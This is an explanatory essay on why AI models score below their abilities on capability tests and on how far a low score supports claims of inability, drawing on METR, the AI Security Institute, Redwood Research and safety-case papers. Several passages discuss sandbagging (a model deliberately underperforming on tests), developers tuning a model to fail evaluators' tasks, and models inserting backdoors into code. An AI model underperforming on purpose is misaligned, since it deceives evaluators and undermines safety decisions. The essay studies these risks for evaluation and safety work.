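# Incomplete elicitation as an explanation of low AI capability scores

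## Why a model can score low on something it can do

A capability test measures what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Testers give the model a task, such as a page of arithmetic problems or a faulty program to repair, and a person or software scores the result. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. The score also depends on the testers' choices. They write the prompt, which is the text the model receives ("Ann had 12 apples and gave away 5. How many are left?"), decide whether the model may use a calculator or the internet, limit how long it may work and choose a scoring rule. These choices and the model version together form the set-up. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability but did not show it in that set-up.

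Elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to perform its best on a task, for example by rewriting an unclear prompt. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's test score and the score it would have gotten with better elicitation. If a model solves 20 problems out of 100 and would have solved 60 with a better prompt, the gap is 40 points.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on two sets of arithmetic word problems. Given only the question, the model got 17.7% of the MultiArith set and 10.4% of the harder GSM8K set right. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised the scores to 78.7% and 40.7% on the same questions, without any retraining.

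The procedure used two prompts. The first contained the question and the added sentence, and the model continued it by writing out a line of reasoning. The second repeated all of that text and ended with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completed with a number. In the plain condition, the model had to give the number immediately. The usual explanation for the difference is that a language model generates text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text before it, so writing out intermediate results helps with later steps.

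The researchers tried 16 phrasings on MultiArith to see whether any extra text would have worked as well. "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5% and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, about the same as no addition, while "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the differences, because the model always produced its most probable continuation and a repeat should give the same score. The original sentence brought no gain on commonsense questions (on one set the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%) and was not effective in small models. That pattern fits the view that the prompt drew on an ability the larger models already had.

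In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), the podcast host Daniel Filan raised the objection that the person who found the prompt did part of the thinking. Barnes co-founded METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. She answered that a prompt that helps across a wide range of tasks is fair, because a user could include it every time, but that hints for one narrow kind of task need more care. "Let's think step by step" meets her condition fairly well. Kojima and colleagues applied it unchanged to 12 datasets, and it raised scores on most of the arithmetic sets and all the symbolic and other logical ones.

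That one sentence raised the model's score on MultiArith by 61 points. But with eight worked examples in the prompt, each showing its reasoning, the same model reached 93.0%, so the gap between its original score and its ability was at least 75 points. Testers can only measure this gap against the best method anyone has tried, and the true gap may be larger.

Developers have since built this trick into their models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models are now fine-tuned to reason step by step, or in a "chain of thought". OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises users of its reasoning models to leave out the old instruction, since these models already reason internally and it can sometimes hinder them. The amount of reasoning still varies between conversations. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes asking ChatGPT-5 to count references. The first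 time, it answered in less than five seconds and gave the wrong count, 77. The second time, it reasoned for about 400 seconds and gave the correct count. This is a single anecdote, but a test that recorded only the first reply would have scored the model as unable to count the references.

### Four shortfalls in elicitation

Weak prompting held the score down in the arithmetic case. Barnes points out that a model trained on one message layout can also look far less intelligent when testers use another.

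Missing tools and poor scaffolding can also make a model score below its ability. A tool is software that the model can operate, such as a Python interpreter for long multiplication. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that lets it act in steps, use tools and manage memory. For example, it might run a command that the model has written, paste the output into the next prompt, and repeat until the model submits an answer. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) asks testers to give the model at least a chance to reason in writing, a command line whose output it can see, and a way to handle tasks involving more text than it can take in at once. A model without these may fail a long programming task for reasons that have little to do with its programming ability.

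A model can also score low because it has too little inference compute, the computation it uses while working on a task. Testers usually measure this in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, and a token budget caps how many it may use in one run. Extra compute also allows repeated attempts. Kojima and colleagues report that Google's PaLM 540B scored 43.0% on GSM8K with the step-by-step sentence, and 70.1% when it attempted each question repeatedly and its most common answer counted as final.

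Benchmarks, which are standard sets of automatically scored tasks, tend to run on low budgets because an expensive run can't be repeated hundreds of times. For example, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of about $20,000 for one Anthropic experiment in which AI agents (models that act in steps through a scaffold) wrote a C compiler.

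Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples or rewards. For instance, a model that keeps getting the syntax of tool commands wrong can be trained on correctly formed ones. METR's guidelines call for at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal over many steps. Outside testers can do this only if the developer gives them access. Barnes and her colleagues didn't have that access when they tested GPT-4 before its release, so they corrected by hand some errors that they expected fine-tuning or better software to remove. Because the model handled web pages badly, a person stood in for the browser, describing pages and clicking buttons on request. The model still failed at further steps, which made the low result more convincing than if the testers had left those errors uncorrected.

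The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Small shortfalls also compound. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) illustrate this with nine features of a test, including the choice of model. If each feature preserves 90% of the best attainable performance and the losses are independent, 0.9⁹, or about 39%, remains. They add that independence is a simplification, because strength in one feature can make up for weakness in another.

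### Other causes of a low score

A score can also be low for reasons outside these four.

1. The task, the grader or the test environment is broken. METR's examples include scoring programs that mark wrongly, missing files, and instructions with more than one reasonable reading. Kapoor and colleagues add obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs off a website) or a limit on requests. The 2022 arithmetic study contains a neat case. On questions about whether a flipped coin was still heads up, where guessing should give about 50%, text-davinci-002 scored 12.8% with one phrase for collecting the final answer and 53.8% with another. The lower figure probably reflects the form of the replies more than their content.

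2. Chance. METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point task. A tester who made only one run would most likely have recorded a failure. People have the same trouble: Barnes recalls a research engineer from Anthropic who got no score at all on one of METR's tasks, having spent the whole time on an ambitious approach that did not work out.

3. Refusal. The model declines because the request looks harmful, or it replies that a language model cannot use the internet when it has a working browser. In AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute asks developers for a "helpful only" version of each model and the ability to switch safeguards off, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

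4. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test. Barnes thought in 2024 that the models of the day were not capable enough to do this strategically, and that it would become more plausible.

5. Real inability. The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, say, or lacks the specialist knowledge that the task needs.

These causes are not sharply separated. METR groups bugs, refusals and poor scaffolding as "spurious failures", meaning failures with an easy, general fix, after which the tester can run the task again. It describes a "real" failure as one with no obvious fix, where it is uncertain whether further elicitation would help. Testers can therefore attribute a low score to real inability only provisionally, after they have dealt with the other causes. METR had not tested this classification by experiment when it published the guidelines, and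 it calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### Who relies on low scores, and what mistakes cost

Before releasing a new model, developers test whether it has crossed a danger threshold, such as the ability to give serious help with a cyberattack. A low score supports releasing the model with lighter safeguards, but incomplete elicitation can also produce a low score. European rules already address this problem. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's AI Code of Practice must use elicitation methods that are at least state-of-the-art and match what potential misusers could do. Low scores also serve as evidence in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One common form of safety case argues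 that the model is unable to do the harm in question.

The third group, probably the largest, is researchers who report that AI cannot do something. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluate language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was switched on. As a hypothetical example, they describe a clinical study that tests a small, cheap model without reasoning or tools and is reported in the news as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". They did not rerun any of the studies, so it is unknown how many of the negative findings would change with a stronger model and a better set-up.

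If a tester wrongly concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the developer may release it with too little protection, and users may then discover the ability. This mistake is hardest to undo with open weights, because anyone can download the model and the developer has no control afterwards. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's test result as a lower bound because someone else with a better harness or more compute may exceed it. The AI Security Institute wrote that its own early methods had "a long way to go" before they came close to what a well-motivated actor could achieve.

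Governments and companies also lose time to prepare when a test misses a capability. In one of Kapoor and colleagues' experiments, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. The researchers told Apple four weeks before they published their results, because app stores may soon have to deal with automated spam submissions. If they had wrongly concluded that the agent couldn't do this, Apple would not have had that warning.

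Conversely, a developer who wrongly suspects a hidden ability may withhold a useful model or pay for unnecessary safeguards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes the danger from AI seriously, says that the limits of testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous capability exists. Elicitation can also push a score too high. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns of overestimates when testers treat real failures as spurious, and the AI Security Institute warns of the same result when testers tune a set-up on the tasks they use to measure it. The standard protection is to improve the set-up on a development set of tasks and hold back a separate test set for the measurement.

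## Stating what the low score is meant to rule out

The sentence "the model cannot do X" is incomplete. Before anyone can test it, they need to know what help the model gets, how much it may cost to run, who is using it and how long the claim should hold. Suppose that testers give a model 40 tasks, each of which asks it to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. They provide a command line and 200,000 tokens per task, and the model solves two. From that score, someone might make any of four inability claims, from weakest to strongest:

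1. Set-up claim: this version of the model, with this prompt, these tools and this token budget, failed nearly all of these tasks.
2. Product claim: the model, as the company sells it, fails at such tasks for ordinary users.
3. Actor claim: the model fails for someone with a stated level of skill and money, such as three experienced programmers who have $10,000 and a month to spend.
4. Limit claim: no further training or tooling would make the model succeed.

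### The evidence each claim needs

A set-up claim needs a full record of the set-up, a working scoring rule, and enough tasks and repeated runs to make bad luck an unlikely explanation. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis". A weakness becomes meaningful only when it recurs across a group of similar items.

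For a product claim, testers have to use the model as customers do, through the same app and with the same hidden instructions, tools and content filters. The tasks should also resemble those that customers bring. Refusals count as failures because they leave the customer's task undone. Customers of a commercial web app can usually change only the prompt, as Harding and Sharadin note in their philosophical paper *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Some customer-service bots offer only a fixed menu of questions, so their users can't change even the prompt.

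Harding and Sharadin also separate what a model can do from what people can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model's help even if the model could not create it alone. The model attempted the 40 software tasks by itself, so its results would be weak evidence about what users could achieve with its help.

To support an actor claim, testers need to describe the actor and be at least as strong themselves. The AI Security Institute says malicious actors differ in technical skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject (which helps them write prompts and judge the answers), and access to computing power. In the example, $10,000 would buy far more than 200,000 tokens per task, so the score is weak evidence of what the three programmers could do. The testers would have to spend a similar amount, or show that spending more no longer helped.

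The limit claim is close to untestable if taken literally. Harding and Sharadin point out that fine-tuning differs from ordinary training only in degree. With enough further training, a developer would in effect be building a new model from the old one's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the new model might do almost anything that a model of that design can learn. The claim becomes testable if it limits the amount of fine-tuning, for instance "no fine-tuning that uses less than 1% of the original training compute would make the model succeed". Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of fine-tuning needed to bring out an ability could measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

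Evidence for a stronger claim usually supports the weaker ones too, but not always. For example, a small expert team may fail to elicit a capability that one of a million customers does, because the customers will together try far more prompts. METR similarly says that the danger from widely deployed models may come from many users trying many different approaches.

### What it means for a model to have a capability

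Anyone who goes beyond the set-up claim assumes that an ability can exist without showing. Cognitive scientists describe this as the difference between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when prompted. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics. A native English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim", but someone who speaks only English fails to understand Mandarin because they don't know the language.

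Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to AI, mainly to systems that classify images. One of his two examples from psychology is that babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but this might only reflect poor motor control. Researchers therefore tested babies with puppet shows, which they only had to watch. The babies stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface, as if the floating surprised them, so they knew something that their behaviour with toys had hidden.

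The other case had the opposite result. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, but that might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone concludes that if a failure remains after researchers have removed the obvious obstacle, they can more safely conclude that the ability is missing. Milliere and Rathkopf (2026) apply the same distinction to large language models.

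This leaves open what counts as a language model's competence. Harding and Sharadin think most AI researchers use a loose definition, on which a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions, including the prompt, the tools and the method of choosing each next word. The model must succeed reliably over a range of examples because a program that output random text would have some small chance of producing any answer, and would have nearly every ability if one correct answer were enough. The definition doesn't require success in one particular set-up because a different prompt may reveal an ability the model already had.

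Harding and Sharadin object to the looser definition because a model can succeed by coincidence. Suppose a user instructs a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the correct answer without doing the addition. The same problem arises when a model has memorised a benchmark's answers from its training data.

Their own definition, the conditional analysis of model abilities, adds a requirement to exclude such cases. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at X. As a shorthand, they say that the model succeeds when it "tries", without claiming that it has intentions. They also offer a practical test of trying. The output should change when the tester changes something relevant (23 becomes 24) and stay the same when the change is irrelevant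 ("+" becomes "plus"). The model that always answers 57 fails the first half of this test.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant. They also expect that researchers will sometimes have to examine a model's internal workings, because behaviour alone cannot settle every question about what it is doing.

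Because the definition requires success under only "some" conditions, one set-up in which the model succeeds reliably is enough to prove an ability. Proving that the model lacks the ability would require every possible set-up to fail, and nobody can run them all. Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure is to try several sets of conditions and conclude that the model is "not able" if it succeeds reliably under none of them. That conclusion can be wrong if the model would have succeeded under conditions that weren't tried.

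Harding and Sharadin's procedure also discards outputs that were not attempts. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 tasks and solves 27 of the remaining 30. Its raw score is 27%, but it succeeded in 90% of its attempts. The higher figure is better evidence about the underlying ability, although the 30 tasks may have been unusually easy. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about a whole field when the model tries only a narrow range of tasks.

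On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model with a filter that blocked every harmful output would keep its general ability and lack only the ability "in that deployment". Safety training is harder to classify. If training worked so well that no prompt could ever make the model try to produce hate speech, most people would say it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Philosophers raised this objection to similar accounts of human ability in the 1960s. Harding and Sharadin accept it as a problem and point to a possible repair, counting only actions that the model has some real probability of taking.

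"Reliably" also needs a number. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) bases capability on the probability *p* that a model solves a given task within a fixed compute budget. Below a threshold ε, very close to zero, the task is effectively impossible for the model. Above a higher threshold δ, the model can do it dependably. Many disputes about inability concern tasks in between. If *p* is 3%, a customer who asks once will nearly always see a failure, but an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of at least one success. The product claim could therefore be true for that customer while the actor claim is false for the attacker. Harding and Sharadin also allow the required reliability to vary, since even one success may be a concern for some harmful abilities.

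### Deciding how much improvement to allow for

Testers who need to report that a model cannot do something can't try every possible set-up, so they have to decide which ones matter. Under METR's guidelines, the score should reflect what the model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", which includes fine-tuning and better prompts, tools and scaffolds. The target is therefore higher than the model's performance as delivered, but well below what unlimited further training could achieve.

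METR gives three reasons for trying to measure more capability than a model shows as it stands. Someone may modify the model, especially if its weights are published or stolen. Even without modification, it is hard to put an upper limit on what the model might achieve with clever prompts and tools. And outside evaluators may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail their tasks while leaving most of the ability intact. This is harder to get away with if the evaluators do their own active elicitation.

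The word "plausible" makes this target vague. METR doesn't tie it to a sum of money or level of skill, so two careful teams could set different limits. But METR does ask evaluators to declare that they don't expect another team to improve significantly on their test score, and it suggests testing this prediction by having another team try.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a paper from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, starts from the danger that a test should help to rule out. It defines a capability evaluation as a test that produces an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a system) that a model inserts into a company's code each month. Testers choose a similar but safer task, elicit the best performance they can on it, and use the result to estimate a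 limit for the real risk.

Redwood distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most a person could get out of the model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates what the model itself might do if something in real use set off dangerous behaviour that did not appear in testing. In both cases, testers use a substitute that should be at least as dangerous as the real threat. For a malicious user, the substitute is a red team paid to attack the system. For an untrustworthy model, it is a version of the model that behaves as badly as the original plausibly might.

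The same low score can be good evidence about what people could do with a model but poor evidence about what the model might do itself. If an excellent red team cannot get a model to write a working cyberattack, that is a reason to think weaker attackers would fail too. But if the model were sandbagging, the red team's failure would not show what the model might do in deployment. Testers would first have to rule out sandbagging, or remove it, perhaps by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task.

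Both estimates are easier in a fixed deployment, where neither the model nor its surroundings change. For human attackers, the question is then whether the red team has more labour and skill than the people it represents. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists. If other researchers publish better scaffolds, the contractors can use them too.

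Most deployments change, however. Scaffolds and fine-tuning methods improve, so a claim that was true in January may be false by December. Redwood proposes forecasting these improvements and treating the deployment as a series of fixed periods, with a new evaluation as conditions change. This works while the developer controls the model, because if a new scaffold makes the model dangerous, the developer can notice and respond, for example by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model.

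A developer cannot recall open weights. People who download the model can fine-tune it, or run it without the developer's content filter and use abilities that the filter blocked in the original product. The claim that supports the release therefore has to cover what the most capable people who might get the model could do with it, including with methods developed later, for as long as people keep using it. Redwood doubts that any developer can find a substitute for the whole machine-learning research community.

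Such a developer needs something close to a limit claim, though it can still bound the claim by budget and date. It might claim that nobody with less than $1 million could make the model succeed using methods likely to exist by the end of 2028. To support this, it would have to test the model with today's elicitation methods and forecast future ones. METR's guidelines allow for part of this by adding a safety margin to the measured score to cover what the model might do with more elicitation, scale or time. The developer of a closed model has the same problem, though less severely, if someone might steal the weights.

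### How published claims outrun their tests

Academic papers often make much broader claims than their set-ups support. To measure this, Gringras and Salahshoor collected 112,303 records that matched keywords for language models in OpenAlex, an index of academic publications. They used a language model to read the titles and abstracts and pick out the 18,574 papers they audited. Where a paper tested several models, they generally used the most capable one.

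They then compared that model with the best one publicly available at the time of the study. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The median gap across the 12,668 papers for which they could make this comparison was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). They estimate that the gap grew by about four points a year.

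The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full texts stated when testing took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, which gives a median gap of 10.45 points. Assuming no delay would raise the median to 14.84, and assuming a year would lower it to 3.83. In the 746 papers that stated a usable date and tested a model with an index score, the median was 3.52. This may be because studies typically take longer than 180 days to appear, or because researchers who record their dates also choose newer models. In either case, 3.52 is the safer figure for papers with known dates, while 10.45 depends heavily on the assumed delay.

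Both figures reflect only which model a study used. A study that used the best model available would have a gap of zero even if it used a poor prompt and no tools.

The mismatch in wording is easier to establish. Just over half of the abstracts generalise to "AI" as a whole, and the odds of an abstract doing so rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Few papers describe their set-ups well enough for a reader to narrow the claim to what was tested. Of the abstracts that evaluate models with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% disclose whether it was on, while the share among full texts is about ten times as high. Of the full texts on models that can use tools, 5.6% disclose whether the model had access to any, and 1.18% report every setting that applied.

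Gringras and Salahshoor also checked whether papers with negative conclusions about AI tested models that were further behind, and did not find that they did. The estimated difference from papers with positive conclusions was −0.29 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.79 to 0.20.

Gringras and Salahshoor caution that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", since a newer model with reasoning and tools might fail in the same way. A conclusion limited to the tested set-up would hold whether or not it did. In their hypothetical clinical study, the claim "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" lacks the qualifier "GPT-4o mini, reasoning off, no tools, no web search". The study could support the claim with that qualifier added. They propose a 13-item reporting checklist so that papers include such details.

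## How strongly a low score counts against a capability

Suppose that testers report that a model solved two of 40 software tasks and conclude that it cannot find and exploit software flaws. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The model scored low on the tests.
2. A model with the ability would have scored high on those tests, as the testers ran them.
3. Therefore, the model lacks the ability.

If the first two statements are true, the third must be true. Anyone with the test records can check the first. The second is a counterfactual claim about how a capable model would have done in the same set-up. It is false if a capable model would have needed a debugger that the testers didn't supply, or ten times as many tokens. The second statement is therefore true only if the elicitation was good enough.

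The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the word "warrant" for the principle that connects an argument's evidence to its conclusion, and "rebuttal" for a circumstance in which that principle fails. The warrant here is the second statement. Its rebuttals are the other causes of a low score, such as a broken scoring program, a refusal by the model, or a budget that ran out. Two people who agree that the model scored two out of 40 can still disagree about its ability if only one of them accepts the warrant.

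### Arguing from missing evidence

Logicians call this kind of reasoning an argument from ignorance. It concludes that something is false because nobody has found evidence that it is true. Walton (2008), in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, defends many uses of it, although textbooks often list it as a fallacy because missing evidence can't strictly prove anything. In one of his examples, historians examined tombstones, accounts of campaigns and other sources, found no posthumous military decorations, and concluded that the Romans did not award them. Their conclusion is reasonable, although a single new inscription could overturn it.

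Walton and his colleagues catalogued about sixty common patterns of argument. Each pattern comes with "critical questions" about the points where it tends to fail (*TRACE*, 2026). In *On Arguments from Ignorance*, Hinton (2018) proposes two questions for the argument from ignorance: whether reliable evidence is really missing, and whether it would be reasonable to expect such evidence if the claim were true.

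In the software example, the first question is already somewhat hard to answer, because the two solved tasks are evidence of at least some ability and the scoring program may have rejected other correct solutions. The second question is usually harder. Hinton says no general scheme can settle it, and whoever makes the argument must show that the answer is yes.

How strongly a low score counts against a capability depends largely on how thoroughly evaluators searched for it. Cummings (2013), in *Public health reasoning*, gives two conditions under which an argument from ignorance is strong: the body of relevant knowledge is effectively complete, and someone has searched all of it. Her example is a 1987 study of scrapie, a brain disease of sheep. The researchers had spent 15 years investigating scrapie and a similar human disease in France, and also reviewed the world literature. They found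 no evidence that people could catch scrapie and concluded that they could not. Cummings considers this conclusion well supported.

British scientists later relied on that conclusion, by analogy, when they assessed the risk from BSE ("mad cow disease"), which turned out to infect people. The search had been thorough for scrapie, but it could not show that a different disease was harmless. Testers make a similar inference when they use failed practice tasks to support a claim about real attacks, or apply results from one set-up to another.

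No test of a model can fully meet Cummings's conditions, because nobody can try every set-up. Testers can still make a strong case that a model lacks a capability, even beyond the set-up they tested, if they tried the changes most likely to help.

### How safety cases state the assumption

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an inability argument as a developer's claim that its AI system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out what such an argument would look like for cyberattacks. They broke the main claim into smaller claims until each was specific enough to support with evidence.

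The top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The next level covers particular threats, such as a person without technical expertise who uses the model to attack a power grid or other critical infrastructure as effectively as a trained beginner could. Testers can't stage that attack, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that call for similar skills. The proxies here are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. Testers run the exercises in several ways, for example with the model working alone or with a person supervising it, and compare the scores with a threshold based on what people at different skill levels can do.

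Even if every score falls below the threshold, the argument still needs the claim that testers elicited the model's capabilities as fully as the threat requires. Goemans and colleagues divide this into the claim that testers put enough work into prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and the claim that the model was not sandbagging. How much work is enough depends on the attacker.

Several kinds of evidence could indicate that the testers did enough to elicit the model's capabilities. Independent reviewers could read the testers' notes and the transcripts of individual runs. Testers could follow published guidelines and watch public leaderboards for better scaffolds. They could also fine-tune the model on examples of successful work.

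Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", or ways this evidence could mislead. People who find a better method may keep it secret. A government may have a private collection of software flaws that would make better training examples than anything the testers have. Fine-tuning can also fail if the examples show a strategy that doesn't suit the model. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the danger threshold low enough to allow for some hidden capability. They explicitly assume, without giving evidence, that too little effort and sandbagging are the only important sources of poor elicitation.

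Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that developers' safety plans specify what happens if a model succeeds at the proxy tasks, but only imply that a model that fails them probably lacks dangerous capabilities and is safe to release. That conclusion follows only if the developer has thought of all the relevant threats, nobody could carry out the real attack without being able to do the proxy task, and the elicitation was adequate. Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should require developers to publish and justify assumptions like these.

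Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the elicitation assumption for misuse by people. Testers can have advantages that the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. If they still fail, a customer whose use the developer monitors will probably fail too. The assumption is much harder to justify for harm that a model might do on its own. There is no human attacker to compare the testers with, so they would have to get close to the "true limit" of the model's abilities. They might not know the right method, or the model might underperform on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could currently justify the assumption here.

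They would allow no conclusion about the model's capabilities beyond the specific tests if a developer can't justify its assumptions, leaving only the set-up claim. For high-risk systems, they also want development to stop unless the assumptions hold "with very high probability". Goemans and colleagues are more willing to use an imperfect argument, because writing it down shows where people disagree and how it could fail. They present each claim as true or false, but acknowledge that developers will be more confident in some claims than in others, and suggest attaching probabilities.

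### Calculating the effect of a low score

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has an ability after it has scored low:

P(capable | low score) = P(low score | capable) × P(capable) ÷ P(low score)

The vertical bar means "given". P(capable) is the prior, the probability that someone would have given before seeing the result. P(low score) covers both ways in which a low score can arise:

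P(low score) = P(low score | capable) × P(capable) + P(low score | incapable) × P(incapable)

As an illustration, suppose the prior probability that a model has the capability is 0.30, and that an incapable model would score low with probability 0.98. The other 2% allows for lucky guesses and leaked answers. Let *e* be the probability that a capable model would score low in this set-up.

Suppose there are 1,000 models, of which 300 have the ability and 700 do not. Of the 700, 686 score low. If *e* is 0.6, 180 of the 300 capable models score low too. That makes 866 low scores, of which 180, or about 21%, come from capable models. A low score therefore reduces the probability that a model has the ability from 30% to 21%, which is a small change for a result that someone might report as "the model can't do it".

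If better elicitation lowered *e* to 0.1, only 30 capable models would score low, out of 716 low scores in total, and the probability that a low-scoring model is capable would fall to about 4%. To lower it to 1%, *e* would have to be about 0.023, meaning that testers miss the ability in only about one capable model in 43.

The prior matters as well. This table shows the probability that the model is capable after a low score, for three different priors:

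| Chance that a capable model scores low (*e*) | Prior 5% | Prior 30% | Prior 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 5% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 3% | 21% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 4% | 19% |
| 0.023 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

In the top row, capable and incapable models are equally likely to score low, so the test provides no evidence about the ability and the prior doesn't change. The table also shows that a final figure of 3% or 4% can come from a poor test of an unlikely ability or a good test of a fairly likely one, and someone who reads only that figure can't tell which. The prior might come from similar models or related tasks, and people often disagree about it, so a careful report would give the prior and *e* separately.

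The value of *e* also depends on which inability claim is being made. If the testers used the normal app as customers do, *e* may be quite low for a product claim and very high for an actor claim about the three experienced programmers.

Testers usually have to estimate *e* by judgment, but some evidence can help. They can try their elicitation method on models known to have the ability and count how often it fails to reveal it (see the section on fine-tuning). They can check how many earlier low scores rose when someone improved the set-up without changing the model. They can also include a few easy tasks that use the same tools. If a model that can program fails to open a file, the tools are probably at fault and *e* is high. If it opens the file, that problem is less likely, but the budget or the prompt could still be inadequate.

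Showing that *e* is very low takes a lot of this evidence. Suppose a team tries its method on 20 models it knows to be capable and finds the ability in all 20. At 95% confidence, the team can conclude only that *e* is below about 0.14. With a prior of 30%, the probability that a low-scoring model is capable could still be as high as 6%. To show that *e* is below 0.023, the team would need to test about 130 models known to be capable without a miss, and those models would have to resemble the one it is worried about.

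### Why more failed runs may add little

Suppose a model attempts a task 60 times in one set-up and never succeeds. If its true success rate were *p*, the chance of 60 failures would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the model's success rate is below 4.9%.

A low score applies only to the set-up used in the test. In the 2022 arithmetic study, a tester who asked the model thousands more questions with the plain prompt would have measured its low score more precisely, but would not have learned that adding one sentence to the prompt would raise it.

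The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Since the model in that study did not vary its answers at random, asking the same question 60 times would have counted as only one run.

Even for the tested set-up, a limit of 4.9% may not be reassuring, since an attacker can make many attempts. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 runs without a success.

Testers can also go wrong by treating failures in different set-ups as independent. Suppose a capable model has a 0.5 chance of failing in each of two set-ups. If the failures were independent, it would fail in both with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But if the second set-up uses the same scaffold and only rewords the prompt, whatever caused the first failure will probably cause a second. The chance of a second failure, given the first, might then be 0.9, which makes the chance of failing in both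 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

Still assuming that an incapable model scores low throughout with probability 0.98, the first failure reduces the probability that the model has the ability from the 30% prior to about 18%. A second, independent failure would reduce it to 10%, but a failure in the reworded set-up reduces it only to 16%.

The difference grows as testers add set-ups. To bring *e* below 0.023, they would need six independent set-ups, each with a 0.5 chance of hiding the ability, but 31 if each failure after the first had a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones. Even 31 is optimistic, since a long run of failures makes it more likely that all the set-ups share a problem. A report that lists 31 prompts may therefore contain less evidence than one with six very different set-ups.

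Further testing is more informative when it changes whatever the earlier set-ups had in common, for instance by using another scaffold, supplying missing tools or bringing in a team with a different background. A second team adds less if it works from the same guidelines and makes the same mistakes.

### Whether "you did not try hard enough" can be refuted

One objection to the idea of an elicitation gap is that it makes claims about a model's hidden abilities impossible to refute. After any failed test, a critic can say that the testers did not try hard enough, and can repeat the complaint if they try harder and fail again.

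Walton discusses a similar problem with accusations of spying. An innocent person can hardly prove that they are not a spy, because a real spy would hide the evidence. He thinks the best response is usually to ask the accuser for evidence. Testers can likewise ask the critic what they should have done differently.

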